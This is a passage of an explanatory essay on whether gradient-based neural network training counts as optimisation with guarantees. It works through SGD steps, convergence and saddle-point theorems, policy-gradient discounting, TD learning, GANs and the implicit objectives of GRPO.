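# Is Gradient-Based Training of Neural Networks an Optimisation Process with Guarantees?

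## How a network is trained, and four things "it optimises" can mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes a list of numbers as input (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say) and returns another list (a score for "cat" and a score for "dog"). The input passes through layers, each of which multiplies what it receives by a table of numbers, adds a further number to each result, and then applies a simple non-linear rule, often one that turns every negative value into zero. The adjustable values are the numbers in the tables and the numbers added to the results, and they are called parameters, or weights. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, describe a speech recogniser of that period with five to seven layers and tens of millions of parameters.

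Training usually starts with random values for the network's parameters and adjusts them slightly, many times, in a direction that should improve the network's answers. Textbooks treat this as optimisation, the branch of mathematics that studies how to find where a function is lowest or highest. Whether training counts as optimisation, and what people who rely on a trained network can infer from that, depend on what "optimise" means.

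### One step of training, with numbers

The loss on one example measures how far the network's answer is from the right one. The training loss is the average loss over all the training examples. Once the data are fixed, it depends only on the network's parameters.

The smallest useful model is a straight line with two parameters, which predicts w₁x + w₂ for an input x. The four training examples, each an input with its right answer, are (1, 3), (2, 5), (3, 4) and (4, 5). If training starts at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, the line predicts 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the errors are −1, −2, 0 and 0. The training loss is the average squared error, (1 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.25.

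The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that give how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Weissmann (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* that, among all directions of equal length, the loss falls most steeply at the current point along the negative gradient. Gradient descent (GD) therefore updates the parameters w by w ← w − η∇L(w), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss L and η, the step size or learning rate, sets how far to move. In a network, backpropagation computes the gradient. The computer runs an example forward through the layers and stores the intermediate values, then works backward from the error at the output to get the slope for every parameter in a single backward pass.

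Going through millions of examples for every small change would cost too much, so in practice the computer picks a random handful, a batch, and uses the gradient on those. This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Suppose the batch is the first two examples, whose average loss is 2.5:

- slope in w₁: the average of 2 × error × input, which is (−2 − 8)/2 = −5
- slope in w₂: the average of 2 × error, which is (−2 − 4)/2 = −3

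Both slopes are negative, so both parameters should go up. With η = 0.1, the update gives w₁ = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and w₂ = 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. The line now predicts 2.8 and 4.3 for the two examples, and the loss on the batch drops from 2.5 to 0.265. The computer then repeats the process with another batch.

### Which loss, and where the data come from

People usually train a network to do well on new examples, since they already have the answers to the training examples. They want a low population loss, which is the expected error on new examples from the distribution that produced the training data. They can't compute this loss because they don't know the distribution, so they use the training loss in its place. They usually check the result by measuring the trained network's error on examples kept out of training.

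All this describes supervised learning, where every input comes with a right answer. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment and receives rewards instead of right answers, such as a point for winning a game. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the total reward. The program's actions produce the data, so changing the parameters also changes what the next batch will contain. Much of the theory is about the supervised case. Weissmann's notes concentrate on it, and Sun's long survey, *Optimization for deep learning* (2019), omits deep reinforcement learning.

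### Four claims in one word

A person who says that training optimises may be claiming any of the following.

1. The update has an objective: there is a single function of the parameters whose slope the update follows, at least on average.
2. Its steps improve that objective.
3. It ends at an optimum.
4. The result holds on new data.

In supervised learning the first claim is easy to establish, because the update is derived from a loss. The gradient on a random batch can differ from the gradient of the training loss, but the two are equal on average over the random choice of batch. An update rule that isn't derived from a loss may not follow the gradient of any loss, even on average.

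Training can have an objective without every step improving it, as the step worked out above shows. That step lowered the loss on the batch, but the new line misses the other two examples, which the old line fitted exactly, by 1.8 and 2.3. The training loss over all four examples rose from 1.25 to about 2.27. With η = 0.02, a step on the same batch would have lowered it to about 1.02. This agrees with the standard account in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) that a small enough step along the negative gradient lowers the objective, while too large a step may overshoot.

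The failure can occur without random batches. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), an online textbook, runs gradient descent on f(x) = x² from x = 10 with a step size of 0.2. Each step multiplies x by 0.6, and after ten steps x is about 0.06. With the same objective but a step size of 1.1, each step multiplies x by −1.2, so x goes to −12, then 14.4, and f rises from 100 to 144 to 207. Careless settings are not the only cause, since *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) describes a loss curve that goes up as well as down as typical of plain gradient descent on neural networks.

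Gradient descent can lower the objective at every step without approaching a point where the slope is zero. In the earlier example of x² starting from x = 10, if the step size halves each time (1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on), every step lowers f. But the steps shrink so fast that x settles near 2.89, where f is about 8.3 and the slope is far from zero. Sun points out that a decreasing sequence of losses with a lower bound must converge to some value, but that optimisation specialists attach little meaning to this because the value could be anything.

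A sensible step size removes that problem, but descent can still end in a valley that isn't the lowest. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* plots the function x·cos(πx) between −1 and 2, where it has two valleys. The bottom of one is near x = −0.27, at a height of about −0.18, and the bottom of the other is near x = 1.09, at about −1.05. Descent with small steps from x = 0 ends in the shallower valley and stays there. The same chapter counts it as a benefit of SGD that variation between batches can knock the parameters out of a poor valley, so violating the second claim can help with the third.

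Bottou and colleagues give an extreme example of an optimum that fails on new data. A program that sorts documents into two classes stores every training example with its label and answers arbitrarily for any other document. Its training loss is zero, the lowest possible, but this guarantees nothing about its accuracy on new documents. Usually the failure is milder. Dive into Deep Learning plots a smooth curve for the population loss and a wigglier one for the training loss, which is computed from finite data. The population loss is lowest near 1.1 and the training loss near 1.0, so minimising the training loss perfectly still slightly misses the minimum of the population loss.

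A later claim among the four can hold even when an earlier one fails. A network can do well on new data without being at any optimum, and *Dive into Deep Learning* remarks that approximate solutions are often good enough. Training can also target the population loss directly. If SGD uses each example only once, each batch is a fresh sample from the population, and its gradient is on average the gradient of the population loss. *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) uses this fact to bound the population loss after a single pass for convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global one.

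### How a guarantee can be weak

Mathematicians have proved versions of all four claims. The proofs are sound, but the theorems often deliver less than their one-line summaries suggest.

Some guarantees rest on assumptions that networks do not meet. A classical theorem, which both Weissmann and Sun present, covers gradient descent with a fixed step size below 2/L, where L is the smoothness constant, an upper bound on the curvature of the loss everywhere. Sun points out that for neural networks no such global bound exists. For example, a network with one weight in each of two layers multiplies its input by w₁w₂. If it is trained on one example with input 1 and answer 1, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², and its curvature in the direction of w₁ is 2w₂². That is 2 when w₂ = 1 and 20,000 when w₂ = 100, and it exceeds any proposed L when w₂ is large enough. As a fallback for practitioners, Sun says that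 gradient descent with a proper constant step size converges if the parameters stay within bounds during training. But this assumes something about how the run will go, which is a large part of what we wanted to know.

By the same theorem, every limit point of the run is a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but the run may not have a limit point. On the function e^(−w), for example, descent increases w forever, so there is no limit point and the theorem holds trivially. Sun compares this to the sentence "every dragon on the earth is green", which is true because there are no dragons.

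Other guarantees hold only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Convergence rates, where theorists have them, bound the number of steps needed. Without a rate, descent can take a very large number of steps, even in one dimension. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of descent on tanh(x) from x = 4, where the slope is 0.0013. With a step size of 0.1, getting from 4 to 3 takes roughly 3,200 steps.

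Other guarantees hold with a stated probability, which may refer to the random starting point, the random batches or the random draw of the training data. Weissmann reports one about saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. Under suitable conditions and with small constant steps, gradient descent from a random start avoids converging to a strict saddle (one with definite downward curvature in some direction) with probability one. Weissmann adds that this result concerns the limit and does not specify how long escape takes. For example, x² − y² has a saddle at (0, 0). Only a start with y exactly zero gets stuck, and a random start has no chance of landing on that line. But with a step size of 0.1, y grows by a fifth at each step, so a start at y = one millionth needs 76 steps before y reaches 1, and a start at one trillionth needs 152. No fixed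 number of steps is enough for every start off the line.

A worst-case guarantee for a class of functions has to hold for the hardest function in the class, so it may be too loose to be useful for the functions people actually encounter (an error rate of at most 140 per cent, for example). *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, credits classical learning theory with worst-case guarantees and insights about the limit of large samples, but finds that it often fails to explain how large networks behave in practice. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) says that these networks "optimize and generalize better than these classical approaches can guarantee or explain".

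### Whether minimising a loss is the right description

In the textbook view, as given in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), the designer chooses the network and the objective function, and the next major task is to determine the optimal parameters, for example by minimising that function. One can hold this view without confusing the third claim with the fourth. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls the goals of optimisation and deep learning "fundamentally different", because optimisation aims to reduce error on the training data, while deep learning aims to reduce it on new data. The standard remedy is still to minimise an objective, but with an added penalty for solutions one distrusts, such as those with very large weights.

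Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that this is enough. In the abstract of a 2019 workshop talk, *Is Optimization a sufficient language to understand Deep Learning?*, he recalls an old dispute in neuroscience over whether the brain must learn by optimising a single cost function, and suggests that even the mathematics of deep learning needs more than that. Large networks have many parameter settings with a training loss at or near zero, and some perform better on new data than others. Arora argues, at more length in the slides of his *Opening the black box*, that any small change to the training procedure sends the parameters along a different path to a different solution. Performance on new data therefore depends on the path, and the final loss does not show which path was taken.

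His plainest example is matrix completion, the problem of filling in a large table from a few of its entries when the full table has a simple hidden structure. Infinitely many tables match the known entries. The classical method adds a penalty that favours simple tables. Arora and his collaborators instead wrote the table as a product of several matrices and ran gradient descent from small random values, without a penalty. On a 100 by 100 table with 2,000 known entries, products of three or four matrices recovered the missing entries much better than a product of two, although the training loss measured only the error on the known entries.

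According to Arora's slides, when this example has three or more matrices, the path of their product cannot be exactly the path that gradient descent would take on the original loss plus any penalty. So for these models, a defender of the textbook view cannot fully account for descent's tendency towards simple tables by adding a penalty to the objective and treating training as minimisation of the sum. The result leaves open whether some less direct objective would describe where training ends up, and it gives no reason to doubt that the training loss falls.

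Writing seven years after Arora's talk, Simon and colleagues accept parts of both positions. They count an objective among the four components of any deep learning system, along with the architecture, the data and the learning rule, and they describe networks as converging to local minima of a loss landscape. But they hope for a "mechanics" of training that would predict the course of a run as well as where it ends.

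## Whether the update follows the gradient of any objective

An update rule defines a vector field, which gives a direction and a distance to move for every setting of the parameters. The first of the four claims, that the update has an objective, holds if this field is the gradient of some function.

### A test with mixed derivatives

Suppose a function J has slope F₁ in the parameter θ₁ and slope F₂ in θ₂. By the Clairaut–Schwarz theorem, the rate at which F₁ changes with θ₂ must equal the rate at which F₂ changes with θ₁, provided these rates are continuous, because both are the same mixed second derivative of J. With more parameters, the equality must hold for every pair, so the matrix of these rates, which is the Jacobian of the vector field F = (F₁, F₂, …), must be symmetric. If the Jacobian is symmetric at every setting of the parameters, some function has F as its gradient, but if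 it is not symmetric at some point, no function has F as its gradient around that point.

The straight-line model from the previous section passes. Its slope in w₁ is the average of 2(w₁x + w₂ − y)x, which changes with w₂ at a rate equal to the average of 2x. Its slope in w₂ is the average of 2(w₁x + w₂ − y), which changes with w₁ at the same rate. For the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 both rates are 5. SGD on a fixed loss passes as well, since its average step is the full gradient step. (Networks that turn negative values into zero have kinks in their loss, and there the test applies only between the kinks.)

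Several common additions to training change the objective without removing it. Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step. With plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to descent on L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ sets the strength of the decay, because the gradient of the added term is λw. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each step, and data augmentation randomly changes the examples, such as by mirroring a photograph. With either, the average step follows the gradient of the loss averaged over the random choices.

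The loss averaged over dropout can have a different minimum from the loss without dropout. For instance, suppose a model with one weight predicts wx and is trained on one example, with input 1 and answer 1. Without dropout, the loss is (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. If dropout multiplies the input by 0 or 2 with equal probability, the average loss is ½ + ½(2w − 1)², which equals (w − 1)² + w². Dropout therefore adds a penalty of w² and moves the minimum to w = ½.

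This argument holds only if the random choices come from a distribution that does not depend on the parameters, but in reinforcement learning the distribution changes with them.

### When the data depend on the parameters

In reinforcement learning, the network defines a policy, a set of probabilities for the possible actions in each state of the environment. The usual objective is the expected value of the return, which is the total reward in one episode, such as one game. The policy gradient accounts for the parameters' effect on the data by multiplying the return by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken.

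A single choice between two actions is enough to check that this works. Let the policy choose the rewarded action with probability p = σ(θ), where σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The reward is 1 for that action and 0 for the other, so the expected return is p, and its slope in θ is p(1 − p). When the policy chooses the rewarded action, the update is the reward of 1 times the slope of the action's log-probability, which is 1 − p. When it chooses the other action, the reward is 0, so the update is 0. The average update is therefore p(1 − p), which equals the slope of the expected return.

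OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its Spinning Up tutorial, warns that the "loss" a policy-gradient program minimises does not measure performance. Its gradient equals the policy gradient, with the sign reversed, only at the parameters that generated the data. After the first step this equality no longer holds, and lowering the loss further on the same batch is not guaranteed to raise the return.

### The missing discount factor

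Long episodes make it hard to tell which action earned a reward, so most implementations give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The discounted objective is the expected sum of these weighted rewards from the start of the episode.

The gradient of the discounted return contains the discount twice. The inner discount reduces the rewards that follow an action at step t, counting from that action. The outer discount multiplies the credit for the action by γᵗ, because the action came t steps into the episode. Many programs keep the inner discount and omit the outer one. With γ = 0.99, the outer discount would cut the contribution of the 500th step to less than 1 per cent of what it would otherwise be, so including it nearly removes the late steps of a long episode from the update.

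Philip Thomas had left open in 2014 whether the shortened update is the gradient of some other objective. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that it need not be the gradient of any function. Their example has two states. In the first, action a₁ leads to the second state and a₂ ends the episode. In the second, a₁ earns a reward of 1, a₂ earns nothing, and the episode ends either way. Each state has its own parameter, so the policy chooses a₁ with probability σ(θ₁) in the first state and σ(θ₂) in the second. Without the outer factor, the expected update is:

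- F₁ = γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂)
- F₂ = σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

Here σ′ is the slope of σ. At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, σ is ½ and σ′ is ¼. With γ = 0, F₁ is zero everywhere, so its rate of change with θ₂ is 0, while the rate of change of F₂ with θ₁ is ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. If the field were a gradient, these two rates would be equal. For any γ, the second rate exceeds the first by (1 − γ)/16 at this point, and whenever γ is below 1 the second rate is larger at every other point too.

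The same failure appears around a closed loop. If the field gave the slopes of a landscape, the climbs and descents around any loop would cancel. With γ = 0, moving along θ₁ does not change the height. Raising θ₂ from 0 to 2 while θ₁ is 2 adds about 0.335, and lowering it again while θ₁ is 0 subtracts about 0.190. The loop ends about 0.145 higher than it started, so the field cannot give the slopes of any landscape.

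This failure does little harm in the example. The undiscounted expected return is σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), and the update is its gradient with the first component multiplied by γ. When γ is above zero, this is ordinary gradient ascent with a smaller step size for one parameter, so every sufficiently small step raises the return. As Nota and Thomas point out, an update can increase an objective without being its gradient.

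The outcome is much worse in the second example, where the total return falls towards its minimum. A single parameter θ sets the probability p = σ(θ) of choosing a₁ in every state, and γ is 0. At the first choice, the reward is 1 for a₁ and −1 for a₂. At the second, a₁ gives −2 and leads to a reward of 100, while a₂ gives 2 and leads to −100. Always choosing a₁ gives the better first reward and a total of 99, so it is best with or without discounting. But with γ = 0 the update credits each choice only with its immediate reward. The first choice contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and the second −4p(1 − p). Their sum is negative for every θ, so p falls towards 0 and the total return towards −99. The outer factor would have removed the second contribution, and p would have risen.

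The symmetry test does not detect this problem. With one parameter there are no cross-derivatives to compare, and the field is the gradient of −2p, an objective nobody would choose. The two-parameter update improves the return even though it does not follow the gradient of any objective.

Nota and Thomas defend forcing one parameter on every state by arguing that something similar happens whenever the agent cannot fully observe its state or a function approximator represents the policy. A neural network, for instance, uses the same weights in every state. They also say that longer episodes allow similar examples at ordinary settings such as γ = 0.99. Their counterexamples show only what can happen, and they acknowledge that methods without the outer factor have remained effective in practice for reasons that are still unclear.

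Nota and Thomas examined the papers behind all eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library, to see how well researchers understood the point. All eight implementations omit the explicit outer factor, and only one of the papers mentions the omission. The A3C and ACKTR papers misstate what their updates are the gradient of. The SAC paper overstates the case for reading its update as maximising average reward. Three other papers make claims that Nota and Thomas consider misleading.

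These counts come from a more careful revision of October 2026. In the conference version, Nota and Thomas (2020) counted three clearly erroneous papers and held that all eight algorithms follow the update analysed in the paper. In the revision, they note that several of the complete algorithms differ from that update because of replayed data, entropy bonuses and other changes. They also replace the "fixed point" of the second example with a limiting policy, since θ itself goes to minus infinity.

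Setting γ to 1 removes this particular objection, because the outer factor is then 1 at every step and omitting it changes nothing. In the two-state example, the update becomes exactly the gradient of σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂). For smaller γ, *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update without this factor as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted objective. People who train language models usually give one reward for a complete answer and do not discount it, so the objection does not apply in those cases.

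### Value estimates and opposing networks

Many reinforcement learning programs train a second network to predict the future reward from each state. Temporal-difference learning adjusts the prediction for a state towards the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state. This target contains one of the network's own predictions, but the update treats the target as a fixed number.

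Suppose state A always leads to state B with no reward, and B leads to the end with a reward of 1. The update changes the predictions v_A and v_B in proportion to γv_B − v_A and 1 − v_B. The first expression changes with v_B at rate γ, but the second does not depend on v_A, so the field is not a gradient for any γ above zero. Setting γ to 1 makes this asymmetry larger, whereas it makes the policy gradient's asymmetry smaller. The predictions still converge to the right values, v_B = 1 and v_A = γ.

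Nota and Thomas cite a classical theorem showing that, under standard conditions, temporal-difference learning also converges to a unique point when predictions are linear in the parameters and the data come from the policy being evaluated. The error at that point is at most a multiple of the smallest achievable error. The theorem does not extend in general to nonlinear predictors such as neural networks, for which temporal-difference learning can diverge.

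Two networks trained against each other can each have an objective while their joint update has none. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and another classifies images as real or generated, and an improvement in one raises the other's loss. The simplest model of this gives one player the number x and the other the number y. The first player lowers xy and the second raises it, so the joint update is (−y, x). The first component changes with y at rate −1 and the second changes with x at rate 1. This field rotates around the point (0, 0), where neither player could gain by moving. With a step size of 0.1 and both players moving at once, a run that starts at a distance of 1 from that point is at a distance of about 1.64 after 100 steps. (Biology has a counterpart in traits whose advantage depends on how common they are.)

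### The objective of GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular algorithm for training language models on questions with checkable answers. For each prompt, the model produces a group of answers, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the answer's advantage, which multiplies the gradient of its log-probability. In a group of eight with two right answers, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

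Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly, as judged by the checker (which may not reward what its designers intended). Subtracting the average reduces noise and leaves the average update equal to ∇p, up to a constant factor. In a large group the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it makes the average update approximately ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p). Davis and Recht (2025) derived this result in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* and showed that other ways of weighting the answers give other increasing functions of p as objectives. The last two columns of the table give the factor that multiplies ∇p, relative to its value at p = 0.5.

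| Weighting of the answers | Objective for each prompt, in large groups | Factor at p = 0.01 | Factor at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong (REINFORCE) | p | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation (GRPO) | 2·arcsin(√p) | 5 | 5 |
| Average over the right answers only (rejection sampling) | log p | 50 | 0.5 |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the variance | log(p/(1 − p)) | 25 | 25 |

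So under GRPO with very large groups, a prompt that the model gets right once in a hundred tries counts about five times as much as one it gets right half the time. Davis and Recht also give the exact objective for a finite group, and by their formula the factor falls to about 3.4 for groups of 64 and 1.4 for groups of 8. (This assumes that ε, a small constant GRPO adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, is negligible. A larger ε moves the objective towards p.) In a group of 8 at p = 0.01, there is a 92 per cent chance that no answer is right, in which case the group contributes nothing. With groups of 2, the extra weight disappears and the objective is p itself.

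The factor also multiplies a gradient that tends to be small when p is near 0 or 1. If each prompt had its own parameter θ with p = σ(θ), then ∇p would be p(1 − p), and GRPO's average step would be √(p(1 − p)). The hard prompt's step would then be one fifth the size of the step at p = 0.5, compared with one twenty-fifth without the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates this model with 6,000 prompts and groups of 8. Prompts with observed success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 received 17.0 per cent of the total gradient under GRPO and 14.3 per cent under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, so the division increased their share by much less than a factor of five.

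For a single prompt, these objectives all have the same best policy, because every increasing function of p is highest at p = 1. The same is true for many prompts if the network can answer all of them perfectly. The choice of objective matters when prompts share parameters and improving on one limits improvement on another. Suppose one change would raise p from 0.01 to 0.04 on a hard prompt, and another would raise it from 0.50 to 0.54 on a moderate one. The second change increases the expected number of right answers more (0.04 against 0.03), but the first increases 2·arcsin(√p) more (about 0.20 against 0.08).

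Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the rescaled objectives to p itself, and they expect the best choice to vary by task. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes log p, by analogy with the usual supervised loss. Davis and Recht had objected that log p can't naturally be read as a likelihood unless a prompt has only one correct answer. In the newer paper's set-up, each question does have one correct final answer, and the reasoning before it is a hidden variable. The objection still applies to tasks such as writing programs, where many outputs can be correct.

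### Answer length, clipping and stale data

The arcsine result applies to a simplified version of GRPO. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) derive the same formula in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, on the conditions that the model generates fresh answers for every update and that clipping has no effect. Their derivation also ignores a penalty term that keeps the model close to its starting point, and their version gives each answer a single weight, whatever its length.

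GRPO as commonly written divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens (word fragments). *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this division as a source of bias and also finds it in several open-source programs for PPO, an older algorithm. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains that a short right answer receives more encouragement per token than a long one, while a long wrong answer receives less discouragement per token than a short one. Consistent with this, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones when the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO's averaging.

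Dividing by length can also produce an update that is not the gradient of any objective. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a right one of one token with probability a, a right one of two tokens with probability b, and a wrong one of one token with the remaining probability. In a large group the average reward is p = a + b. Without any division, the average update is ∇a + ∇b = ∇p. Dividing by length but not by the standard deviation changes it to ∇a + ½(1 + a + b)∇b. If this were the gradient of a function of a and b, that function would have a slope of 1 in a and ½(1 + a + b) in b. The first slope does not change with b, but the second changes with a at rate ½, so no such function exists. There is still no such function if the update is also divided by the standard deviation.

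*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this version, omitting the standard deviation and keeping the division by length. It describes the omission as recent practice. A variant called DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens, which *HarnessSQL* (2026) contrasts with giving every answer equal weight. If the total is taken over a large group of answers to one prompt, those answers all share the same divisor. The average update on that prompt, before any division by the standard deviation, is then ∇p divided by the average length, so a small enough step still raises p. But the average length changes with the parameters, so this update is not in general an exact gradient either.

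Clipping matters when training reuses answers. Generating answers is slow, so programs often make several updates from one batch, and after the first update the answers come from an older policy. For each token, GRPO divides its current probability by its probability under the old policy. Clipping removes the incentive to raise this ratio above 1 + ε when the answer's advantage is positive, or to lower it below 1 − ε when the advantage is negative. This ε is a separate setting, often 0.2. With that value, if a token in a right answer had probability 0.5 under the old policy, the incentive to raise it ends at 0.6.

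*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that when the old and new probabilities are equal, every ratio is 1 and clipping does not change the gradient. Clipping therefore does not affect the first update after each collection of answers. Later updates follow the gradient of a surrogate, a function defined on the collected answers with their advantages held fixed. Each batch has its own surrogate, so these updates have an objective within a batch, but the derivation of 2·arcsin(√p) does not apply to them.

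*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested how reusing answers affects training. It trained a model with about a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and split each batch of 256 answers into 32 successive updates. With fresh answers for every update, the model solved 52.6 per cent of the problems. Two methods with clipped ratios did about as well, at 52.1 to 53.8 per cent over two random seeds each. Making no correction for the age of the data gave 48.1 and 49.1 per cent. Multiplying by the unclipped ratio, a standard correction for data from an older policy, gave 48.0 and 46.3 per cent, because a few tokens whose probabilities had changed a lot dominated the update. Clipping discarded part of the corrected gradient, but in this small test it produced a better model than the full correction did.

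## What convergence theorems prove about where descent stops

In supervised training the update follows the gradient of a fixed loss, at least on average. That leaves the second claim, that the steps lower this loss, and the third, that they end at an optimum. The basic theorem proves the second claim for small steps, and also shows that the gradient must become small somewhere along the run. But a point with a small gradient need not be an optimum, and much of the later theory tries to prove that training reaches one.

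### The descent lemma

The lemma assumes that the gradient changes by at most a constant multiple of the distance moved: ‖∇L(u) − ∇L(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ for all u and v, where β is the smoothness constant. From here on, L stands only for the loss. Let d be a step from w, and let ⟨a, b⟩ be the dot product of a and b.

1. The change in the loss is the slope added up along the step: L(w + d) − L(w) = ∫₀¹ ⟨∇L(w + td), d⟩ dt.
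2. If the gradient kept its starting value, this would equal ⟨∇L(w), d⟩. After a fraction t of the step, the gradient has changed by at most βt‖d‖, so the error is at most ∫₀¹ βt‖d‖² dt = (β/2)‖d‖².
3. Therefore L(w + d) ≤ L(w) + ⟨∇L(w), d⟩ + (β/2)‖d‖².
4. Gradient descent sets d = −η∇L(w), which gives L(w + d) ≤ L(w) − η(1 − βη/2)‖∇L(w)‖².
5. If η ≤ 1/β, the bracket is at least ½, so the loss falls by at least (η/2)‖∇L(w)‖².

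Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, prove the inequality in line 3 as a version of Taylor's theorem. Line 4 explains the classical limit of 2/β on the step size. Beyond it the bracket is negative, and the inequality allows the loss to rise. (Networks often train beyond this limit, as a later section describes.)

Over T steps, the falls cannot add up to more than L₀ − L*, where L₀ is the loss at the start and L* is its lowest possible value. So η/2 times the sum of the squared gradient norms is at most L₀ − L*. The smallest of these squared norms is at most their average, which gives

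min ‖∇L(wₜ)‖² ≤ 2(L₀ − L*)/(ηT).

With β = 100, η = 0.01, L₀ − L* = 2.3 and a target gradient norm of 0.01, the bound reaches the square of the target, 0.0001, when T = 2 × 2.3/(0.01 × 0.0001) = 4.6 million. The figure of 2.3 is about the logarithmic loss of a classifier that gives ten classes equal probability. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) quotes the bound without the factor of 2, which would halve T to 2.3 million, but the derivation above keeps that factor.

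The bound does not include the number of parameters, which Jin and colleagues give as a reason why gradient descent suits large problems. But the number of parameters can still affect the bound through β. Suppose the two-weight network from the first section grows to eleven layers of one weight each, so that the loss is (w₁w₂⋯w₁₁ − 1)². If every weight is 2, the curvature in w₁ alone is 2 × 1024², or about two million, so η would have to be below one two-millionth. Sun warns that a network's smoothness constant can be exponentially large even when it is finite.

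In the same network, the gradient can be small where the loss is far above its minimum. With every weight at ½, the gradient norm is about 0.0065, which meets the target of 0.01, but the loss is 0.999 and its lowest value is 0.

### The cost of random batches

With SGD, each step uses the true gradient plus an error that is zero on average. Suppose the error's expected squared length is at most σ². The errors point nowhere useful but make the steps longer, so the last term of line 3 grows by (β/2)η²σ² at each step. The same summation as before then bounds the expected squared gradient norm, averaged over the run, by

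2(L₀ − L*)/(ηT) + βησ².

Taking more steps shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. With the numbers above and σ² = 1, the second term is 1, so the bound never gets near 0.0001 however long the run. A smaller η reduces the second term but enlarges the first. Bringing the bound down to 0.0001 takes at least 184 billion steps, with η = 0.0000005, compared with 4.6 million without noise.

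Saeed Ghadimi and Guanghui Lan proved a rate of this kind in 2013. With η proportional to 1/√T, the squared gradient norm falls like 1/√T instead of 1/T, so reaching a gradient norm one-tenth as large takes 10,000 times as many steps rather than 100 times. Larger batches reduce σ², but in the noisy regime they do not reduce the total computation, because a batch ten times as large needs a tenth as many steps but ten times as much computation per step.

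Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, who introduced the stochastic method in 1951, let the step size shrink during the run. They required the step sizes to sum to infinity and their squares to sum to a finite number, as with η_t = c/t. The first condition rules out the stall from the first section, where halving the step each time stopped descent short of the minimum of x². The second keeps the total contribution of the noise finite. For a smooth loss and small enough steps, the two conditions together make the smallest expected gradient norm along the run tend to zero.

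Kumar (2024), in *GD doesn't make the cut*, points out that many training programs break the first condition. They multiply the step size by a constant factor below one at fixed intervals, so the step sizes have a finite sum. If the factor is one tenth, the later stages together add only 11 per cent to the sum from the first stage. A limit theorem with this condition therefore gives no guarantee for such a schedule, though this is not evidence that training stalls, since every real run is finite anyway.

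### Saddle points

Descent stops wherever the gradient is exactly zero, which may be at a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) is the source of the theorem on random starts that Weissmann reports. One of its examples is ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², which has a saddle at (0, 0) and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each step multiplies x by 1 − η and changes y to (1 + η)y − ηy³. A small non-zero y therefore grows until it settles near 1 or −1, while y = 0 stays at 0, as it does on x² − y².

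The general proof starts near a strict saddle. By the stable manifold theorem, the points from which descent never leaves this neighbourhood lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so the surface has zero volume. A run can also start far away and land on this surface after any number of steps. The proof handles these runs with the condition η < 1/β, under which no two points can step to the same place. If distinct points u and v did, their gradients would differ by ‖u − v‖/η, more than the smoothness constant allows. The step is then a smooth map with a smooth inverse, so the set of starting points that reach the surface after k steps also has zero volume, and so does the union of these sets over all k.

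(The example itself has no global smoothness constant, and there two points can share a destination. With η = 0.1, a start at y = √11 lands exactly on y = 0. Lee and colleagues overlook such starts, but they too have zero area.)

*Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the theorem to saddles that form continuous curves and to losses that are smooth only within a region that descent never leaves. The extended theorem still requires two conditions, and networks can violate both.

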